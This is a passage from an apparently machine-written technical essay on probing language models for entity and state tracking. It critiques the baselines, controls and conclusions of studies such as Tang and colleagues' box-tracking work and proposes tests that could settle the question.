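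|---|---|---|---|---|
| move number and square | 0.62 | 33% | 0.62 | 96% |
| also the last four moves | 0.66 | 24% | 0.66 | 96% |
| also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | −30% | 0.81 | 92% |

Nanda and colleagues calculated a simple version of the lowest baseline by always choosing a square's most common state at that point in the game, which was right 61.8% of the time. The probe for absolute colours seems to recover a third of the available information when compared with this baseline, but it recovers none when compared with the baseline that includes who placed each disc.

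The highest baseline identifies the empty squares and gets 64% of the occupied ones right. Since 46% of the squares are empty, its accuracy is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.64 ≈ 0.80. Identifying the empty squares and guessing the colour of the rest would give 0.73, so the linear probe for absolute colours apparently recovered little more than which squares were occupied.

Garg's probes had less training data than the original ones, which could make them look worse. Li and colleagues' best linear probe got 79.6%, but on data with more empty squares. If the highest floor still got 64% of occupied squares right, it would score 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.64 = 0.83 on that data, so the linear probe would still fall below it. The extra training data matter more for the two-layer probe. Garg's two-layer probe got 89% of squares right and recovered 45% of the headroom above the floor, while the original got 98.3% right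 and would recover about 90% by the same estimate.

The floor used decision trees, which are more flexible than a linear probe, but a linear classifier on the same facts still scores 0.76, slightly above the probe. The probe could also score below the floor because the hidden states contain the flips but lack information on who placed each disc. To test this, Garg used conditional probing, training a linear probe on both the placement facts and the hidden state. Adding the hidden state lowered accuracy by 0.1 points for absolute colours and raised it by 18 points for relative ones, which confirms that the effect of flips is linearly readable only with relative labels.

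The choice of floor therefore determines what a score is evidence for. A floor that approximated some of the flips would be higher, and one that simulated all of them would leave the probe no room to score higher. Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe's scores and, if no single choice is obvious, reporting several floors from weakest to strongest.

### Controls that cannot fail

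A comparison can also look stricter than it is. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) probed video question-answering models for whether the frames shown so far contained the evidence needed to answer the question. In one test, they paired two questions with two clips, each containing the evidence for only one of the questions. A predictor that ignores the question gives a clip the same score under both questions, although the correct label is "ready" for one and "not ready" for the other, so its AUROC must be 0.5 whatever the model or the data.

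Such a control cannot fail, so its score reflects a strength of the test's design, not an experimental finding. Ben-Ami and colleagues distinguish it from shuffled labels, whose score they had to measure. Across nine tests, the shuffled-label probes' AUROC ranged from 0.484 to 0.578, so it would have been wrong to assume exactly 0.5. They also compared the probe with the model's confidence in its answer and with raw image features, which may carry real information about the target. On the paired clips, confidence scored 0.588 and the probe 0.727.

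Their results also show how sampling can create a strong baseline. Elapsed time alone had an AUROC of 0.950 when all the "not ready" clips came from before the evidence, but only 0.527 when they came from both before and after it.

The box task also has controls that always score at chance. Every query ends in "the", so before the first layer the final token has the same vector in every text. A probe on that vector must score at chance, even if the words of the text reveal every label. The rule that answers "yes" for every mentioned object is another such control, because its balanced accuracy over those objects is always 50%. Rules that use box numbers are stronger baselines.

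### Floors for the box task

Three simple rules can serve as floors for the box task:

- The mention rule knows only which objects the text names. For the global target, it places each of them in a random box. For the local target, it answers "yes" for all of them.
- The first-box rule leaves each object in the first box that the text names with it.
- The last-box rule places each object in the last box that the text names with it.

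In the worked example, the first-box rule predicts Box 0 for the apple and Box 2 for the jar, and these are its only two errors. The last-box rule predicts Box 1 for the apple and is wrong only for the jar. The scores below cover the nine mentioned objects and, for the local target, all seven queries.

| Rule | Global accuracy | Local recall | Local precision | Local balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
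| mention | 12.7% on average | 100% | 12.7% | 50% |
| first box | 77.8% | 87.5% | 77.8% | 91.9% |
| last box | 88.9% | 100% | 88.9% | 99.1% |

The example query names Box 1, and the last-box rule lists that box's contents perfectly. A local probe that listed the peach, the watch and the apple would therefore not show that the model handles removals. The query about Box 2 is a better test because both box rules wrongly include the jar.

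These floors are high because the example has only three operations. Suppose a text has four MOVEs and four REMOVEs, and each picks one of about nine objects at random. The probability that none of the eight picks a given object from the description is then (8/9)⁸, or 39%, so the first-box rule does much worse. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reports results separately by the number of operations that affect the queried box, since a model can answer correctly by copying the description when there are none. The same breakdown would help with probes. Scoring a probe only on objects that a rule gets wrong would be an even more direct test. For the first-box rule in the example, these are the apple and the jar.

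To compare the rules fairly with a probe, we can train a linear classifier on the information each rule uses, with the same worlds and class weights. For the global target, the input could be eight yes-or-no entries for the object's last-named box, with one entry for "never mentioned". The local target needs an entry for whether this box is the one in the query, because a linear classifier cannot compare two box numbers.

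A global probe that beats the mention floor shows that the hidden state links objects to boxes. Beating the first-box floor is evidence that the hidden state also reflects changes after the description, and beating the last-box floor requires some information about removals. The last-box rule gets all nine objects right if it also checks whether each object's latest operation was a REMOVE. This rule looks up one phrase per object and doesn't follow the boxes through the text, so even a perfect score at the end of the text can't show that the model updated a record step by step.

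## A worked audit: does the model track every box or only the one asked about?

Tang and colleagues conclude that the models they studied gather the contents of one box after the query names it, rather than keeping a running record of all seven. The main evidence is a comparison of probes at the final "the". For CodeLlama-13B, the best scores at any layer, counting only objects that the text mentions, were as follows.

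| Probe | Accuracy | Chance level given in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| global | below 30% | about 12% |
| local | nearly 90% | about 50% |

The mention probes also did well, and Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. Compared with these chance levels, the local probes succeed and the global probes mostly fail.

### The same scores against a constant answer

Uniform chance is a poor baseline here because a constant answer does much better. Averaged over queries about all seven boxes in the worked example, always answering "no" to the local question is right for about 87% of the mentioned objects. Always answering "none" to the global question is right for about 19%, an estimate based on the text generator's settings. The table shows how far the probes move from each baseline toward a perfect score, as a fraction of the gap.

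| Probe | Accuracy | Baseline | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| local | 0.89 | 0.50 (uniform chance) | 0.78 |
| local | 0.89 | 0.87 (always "no") | 0.15 |
| global | 0.30 | 0.125 (uniform chance) | 0.20 |
| global | 0.30 | 0.19 (always "none") | 0.14 |

The local probes do four times as well as the global ones when the baseline is uniform chance, and the paper's conclusion relies on this difference. The two do about equally well when the baseline is constant answers.

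Both constant baselines are estimates for the study's test data, but anyone with the released generator could get exact values by counting the labels in the test sample. Small changes in the baseline greatly affect the local probes' rescaled score, which would fall to 0.08 with a baseline of 0.88 and rise to 0.27 with one of 0.85. We therefore can't tell from accuracy whether the local probes work.

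### Recall and precision at different tokens

Tang and colleagues warn of this problem in an appendix, where they note that non-trivial accuracy can overestimate probes that always predict "not present", and they add recall and precision for several tokens. The last column below estimates balanced accuracy over the mentioned objects, using a method explained further down. It is not from their paper.

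| Where the local probe reads | Model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| final "the" | CodeLlama-13B | 89% | 63% | 57% | 78% |
| box number in the query | CodeLlama-13B | 77% | 36% | 9% | 60% |
| box numbers in operation phrases | CodeLlama-13B | 88% | 29% | 13% | 63% |
| box numbers in operation phrases | Llama-3.1-70B | 85% | 51% | 15% | 71% |

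For CodeLlama-13B, accuracy at the final "the" is only one point higher than at the operation phrases, but recall is more than twice as high and precision is more than four times as high. The probe at "the" finds most of the objects in the box and is far more precise than the mention rule, which answers "yes" for every mentioned object and has a precision of about 13%. These precision and recall figures, rather than the 89%, support the claim that the final token encodes the contents of the queried box.

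The other precision figures need care, because they probably cover different objects from the accuracy figures. If accuracy A, recall R and precision P all described the same objects, they would determine what share of those objects is in the box:

share = (1 − A) / (1 − R + R(1 − P)/P).

For the final "the", this gives 13%, which is about right for mentioned objects. For the other three rows it gives 4% to 5%, which is too low for mentioned objects and too high for all 100 objects, since only about 1% of those are in any given box. Most likely, accuracy covers the mentioned objects and precision covers all 100. False positives for unmentioned objects, such as the rock, would then reduce precision without affecting accuracy. The probes seem to make few such errors at the final "the".

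Recall is the same for both sets, since every object in a box has appeared in the text. We can therefore leave precision aside and work out the share of "no" cases that the probe gets right, using only accuracy, recall and an assumed share π of 13%:

specificity = (A − πR)/(1 − π).

At the final "the", the specificity is (0.89 − 0.13 × 0.63)/0.87 = 0.93, and averaging it with the recall of 0.63 gives a balanced accuracy of 0.78. Varying π between 10% and 16% changes the four estimates by little more than one point.

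An uninformed probe would have a balanced accuracy of 50%. For CodeLlama-13B, the probe clearly does best at the final "the", but the operation phrases also carry some information, especially in Llama-3.1-70B. Some of this information could come from the current phrase alone. In the worked example, six of the correct labels at the operations' box numbers are "yes". A rule that reads only the current phrase would find two of them, the watch after PUT and the apple after MOVE, for a recall of 33%. CodeLlama-13B's recall of 29% is no better. Llama-3.1-70B's 51% is higher, so its hidden states may also contain some of what was already in the box, although the rule's recall would be different in longer texts.

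The paper probes the operation phrases only at the last layer, because the local probes at "the" did best near the end of the network. That layer may not suit the operation phrases, since the ternary probes, which read the same kind of token, did best at about layers 5 to 10. By the last layer, a hidden state has to support predicting the next token, which after a box number is often a full stop. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that a box's contents are missing from earlier layers.

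### Earlier states of the queried box

In both models, probes for the queried box's earlier contents peaked in accuracy at about the same layers as probes for its final contents, but were less accurate. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models don't apply the operations one after another across their layers.

These scores are hard to interpret on their own because the labels overlap. In the worked example, Box 1 first holds the peach, then the peach and the watch, and finally the peach, the watch and the apple. The table compares two sets of answers about the nine mentioned objects. Neither set involves memory of earlier states.

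| Contents of Box 1 to predict | Always give the final contents | Always answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| initial: peach | 7 of 9 right (78%) | 8 of 9 right (89%) |
| after PUT: peach, watch | 8 of 9 right (89%) | 7 of 9 right (78%) |
| final: peach, watch, apple | 9 of 9 right (100%) | 6 of 9 right (67%) |

A hidden state with only the final contents would thus produce fairly high accuracy for earlier states, at the same layers as for the final state. The published results are close to this pattern, so they are not evidence that the model computes the earlier states first. The analysis also covers only texts for which the model gave the right final answer, which are a minority of its attempts. Without solved examples, CodeLlama-13B listed the contents of non-empty boxes exactly in 2% to 29% of cases, depending on the number of operations on the box.

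A more efficient method is also possible. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studied transformers that had to combine a series of permutations, each of which reorders a set of items. Some of these models learned an algorithm that resembles an associative scan, which merges neighbouring operations into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on. Eight operations therefore need three rounds instead of eight.

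Tang and colleagues contrast this with their own result and suggest that a model has less need to compute intermediate states when the text names every object. But a scan's intermediate results are the combined effects of groups of operations, such as "the watch and the apple enter Box 1", and don't necessarily include the box's contents after each operation. The prior-state probe results are evidence against updating one operation at a time, and testing for a scan would require probes with these combined effects as labels.

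### Where a global score of 30% could come from

Local information alone could explain why the global probes scored above 12% at every layer, so these scores need not mean that the model tracks every box. The following calculation, which is not part of the paper's analysis, shows why.

Suppose a hidden state encodes only two things about the watch, which box the query names and whether the watch is in that box (L = 1 if it is, 0 if not). A linear 8-way probe could score the queried box 1, every other box 0, and "none" 2 − 2L. If the watch is in the queried box, "none" scores 0 and the probe correctly predicts that box. Otherwise, "none" scores 2 and the probe predicts "none", which is correct only if the watch is in no box.

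Based on the generator's settings, an estimated 19% of mentioned objects are in no box and about 12% are in the box that the query names, so this probe would be right for roughly 30% of them. If it made the same errors as the local probes, it would be right for about 25%. Class weights discourage the answer "none", and a probe that guessed some fixed box instead of "none" would be right about 20% of the time.

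All three figures are above 12% and none exceeds the published limit by more than a rounding error, even though the hidden state in this example contains no information about the other six boxes. The global scores are therefore not evidence that the hidden state records every box. The test is also flawed because the queried box contributes to the global score. Counting only mentioned objects outside the queried box would remove that contribution.

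### What a failed probe shows

How strongly a failed probe suggests that information is absent depends on how likely the probe was to detect it if it were present. Suppose we start with even odds on whether the final token contains a complete record. If the global probes would detect such a record 90% of the time, their failure changes the odds to 10 to 1 against it, a 91% probability that the record is absent. If they would detect it only 30% of the time, the odds become 1 to 0.7 against it, and that probability is 59%.

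Nobody has measured this detection rate for the box task. The local probes provide a partial check, since they read the same token, used the same optimiser and found their information. Their success rules out some faults, such as a badly chosen learning rate that would have ruined every probe. Three other problems remain:

- The global probes may have had only about eight worlds per object and box, while the local probes had about 56 for each object.
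- Both kinds of probe are linear. A model might store locations relative to one another, or in the order in which the text mentioned the boxes, and an 8-way probe for box numbers could miss this.
- Tang and colleagues tried the other query tokens and the full stop after the last operation before settling on "the". This covers the most obvious places for a complete record in one hidden state, but not every token.

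The global and local probes used texts without solved examples, and the models performed poorly on such texts. Llama-3.1-70B was far more accurate after two solved examples, and the paper reports signs that examples can change how a model handles the boxes. A model that often fails at the task may therefore lack a record of the boxes that it would build if given examples.

The failure of the global probes counts most directly against the strict hypothesis that one hidden state contains information about every object or box. It counts less against the broader idea that the model updates information about each object or box somewhere in the text.

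### A record spread over many tokens

The main evidence for a record spread across the hidden states of different words comes from *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, the 2021 study of beakers and text adventures. Its models, BART and T5, encode the whole input before they produce any output, so the hidden state for an early word can reflect later sentences. Li, Nye and Andreas therefore probed for the third beaker's final contents in the hidden states of the words that had described that beaker at the start.

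In the beaker task, probes worked best on the words for the beaker in question, particularly the colour word. On the words for any other beaker, they barely beat the 32.4% reached by always predicting a beaker's most common final state. So even this study found something more like seven separate records, each located at the words for its own beaker, and no complete record in a single hidden state.

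The text adventures gave a different result. With T5, the probe got every fact right for 94.6% of objects and pairs of objects, and still did so for 93.2% when it read the mentions of a different, randomly chosen object. The small drop could mean that each mention contains information about the whole scene, but it may instead reflect how predictable the games were. Kim and Schuster point out that many facts never changed between games, such as the chest of drawers being in the bedroom. Even among facts that did vary, always giving the most common answer was right 88.5% of the time.

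The 2021 study also supports its case with an intervention. The experimenters used two texts that started with the same seven beakers, the first ending with beaker 1 being emptied and the second with beaker 2 being emptied. They copied the hidden states for beaker 2's description from the second text into the first. If those states contained the beaker's current contents, the model should treat both beakers as empty and avoid pouring from either.

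| Hidden states | BART's next instruction fits both beakers being empty | T5's does |
|---|---|---|
| first beaker emptied | 20.4% | 37.9% |
| second beaker emptied | 16.1% | 29.1% |
| combined | 57.7% | 75.4% |

The effect is large, but Kim and Schuster point out that the final instruction always drained a beaker completely, so the copied states may have carried a trace of the word "drain" rather than any computed contents. Pouring part of one beaker into another would be a better test, because no single word would reveal the result. They also found that the beaker probe was right on only 3.1% of the non-trivial cases. Together, these two problems make the 2021 study weak evidence for real updating.

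The result would also be hard to apply to CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. In these models, later text can't affect the hidden states of earlier tokens, so the first mention of the apple can't encode its later move to Box 1. Any update has to appear at the move or after it. In the 2021 study's text adventures, probing T5 at an object's last mention got 58.6% of complete states right, compared with 51.5% at its first, so an object's latest mention is a sensible place to look.

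Such a record might be hard to distinguish from the text itself. If the hidden state for each operation phrase encodes what that phrase did, then information about every location is available, and the model can combine the relevant phrases after the query. Whether this counts as tracking depends on the definition. Tang and colleagues call a model "incremental" only if it updates a state as it goes, and using cumulative ternary probes, they found no sign of information about earlier phrases at later box numbers.

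### Evidence from interventions and later studies

The paper's predictions about behaviour are the best independent support for its account. If the model tags a removed object without regard to its box, it should fail on three new kinds of text, and it mostly did. These failures don't depend on the number of training worlds or the form of a probe. However, they only concern removal, and a model could keep a running record of the boxes and still handle removals badly.

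No published rebuttal of the study seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest thing to an independent test is *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026), which used four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In its main example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The next sentence is an instruction to swap the items of Box S and Box R, and the model must then give the contents of Box R. The swap sentence names no objects, so the model can't answer by finding the latest sentence that mentions both Box R and an object.

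Oh and Demberg describe two ways the model could get the answer, "sock". It could rewrite its record at the swap, linking Box R to the sock. Or it could keep the original links, record the swap, and apply it when asked about Box R by looking up Box S, which was originally listed with the sock. They call the second method retrieval-conditioned rebinding.

To tell the two apart, they changed one item in the text, for example from a sock to a cup, and copied hidden states from the original run into the changed one to see at which tokens and layers this restored the original answer. Information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the end of the prompt, in late layers. It should have passed through the updated representation of the box if the model had rewritten its record at the swap. Information about the two boxes did pass through the swap sentence, but copying the hidden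 state at the final colon had a stronger effect than copying the one at the end of that sentence. This suggests that the models mostly worked out the new link at the question.

A further test on Gemma-2-9B separated the choice of a position from the choice of an object. Copying the attention pattern of one group of heads from a second text, whose answer was the first object listed, raised the output score for the original text's first object, the rabbit, by 6.79. When the second text listed different objects in the same positions, the score for that text's answer rose by only 0.26. These heads therefore seem to carry the position of the answer rather than the answer itself.

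Oh and Demberg say that their finding agrees with that of Tang and colleagues. The agreement is valuable because Oh and Demberg's method uses no trained probe, and the two studies used different models and a different operation. But Oh and Demberg's main experiments have three boxes and one swap (adding boxes and an irrelevant swap gave consistent results), and they trace the information behind one answer. They would miss a complete record that the model didn't need for that answer. A probe could find such a record, so the two methods can make up for each other's main weakness, although the global probes may have been too weak to find one.

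Both studies also look at models that answer directly, and *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In its task, an agent has to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Background events show that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked, so the agent has to work this out from the history. When Qwen3-8B acted directly, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. When it reasoned in writing before each action, this fell to 1.4–2.3%. Most of the benefit remained when the earlier reasoning was removed from the prompt, so the model was mainly working out the state afresh each time.

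The models also answered direct questions about whether a file was locked. Without reasoning, their answers became less reliable after a lock had changed, and Qwen3-8B's answers leaned towards the old value. This fits the view that these models don't update a record as events come in. But the answers about the locks and the choice of action depended on different parts of the prompt, so a readout of the state was a limited guide to what the agent would do.

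The paper's claim that the model has gathered much of the contents of the queried box by the final "the" is well supported. Its claim that the model does not track every box is plausible, and the later interventions make it more so. The global probes support this second claim less than the gap between 30% and 90% suggests. They are evidence against a complete, easily readable record at the end of the text, but they provide little evidence about weaker or more scattered records.

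### Tests that would decide it

Several experiments could show whether the model keeps a running record of every box or starts searching for the answer only when the query appears. Most could use existing methods with different labels, texts or sample sizes.

| Test | Expected result with a running record | Expected result if the model waits for the query |
|---|---|---|
| Train the global probes on all 27,000 training worlds and score only mentioned objects outside the queried box | accuracy rises well above the best constant answer | accuracy stays near the best constant answer |
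| End the text with "The pin is in Box" and train 8-way probes for all objects at the last token | probes succeed for the pin and for other objects | probes succeed only for the pin |
| Probe all layers at the box numbers of operation phrases, scoring only objects that the phrase doesn't name | probes find objects that were already in the box | probes do no better than a guess based on mentions |
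| Copy the hidden states after the last operation from a text with a different world, then ask about a box which that operation didn't touch | the answer moves towards the other world, if the model uses the record | the answer stays the same |

The query about the pin has a built-in check. A model that answers it correctly must have the pin's location at the last token, so an 8-way probe for the pin should succeed there. If it fails with 700 worlds, the probe or the sample is too weak, and the original global result means little. Drożdż and Heilbron also ask where an object is instead of what a container holds, and the two largest models they tested answer almost perfectly, so a model like those would be a good subject for this audit.

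An experimenter could measure the detection rate directly by adding an artificial record of the objects' locations to the hidden states. The experimenter would assign a fixed random vector to each of the 700 object–box pairs, add the vectors for the current world to the final hidden state, and train the probes on these altered states with the original number of worlds. Repeating this with weaker and weaker vectors would show how faint a record can be before the global probes no longer detect it. A null result on the unaltered states would then suggest that any linear record of this form is fainter than that.

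It would also help to change the task, because a model can answer a query about one box without working out the contents of the other six. Kim and Schuster found that GPT models were more accurate when they listed all the boxes than when they completed one box at a time. Tang and colleagues tested the models' answers in both formats but ran the global probes only on single-box queries. Probing Llama-3.1-70B after two examples that list every box would show whether it builds a complete record when the task requires one. If the global probes still failed just before the model wrote a correct list of all seven boxes, the model would most likely be looking up each box's contents as it wrote that part of the list.
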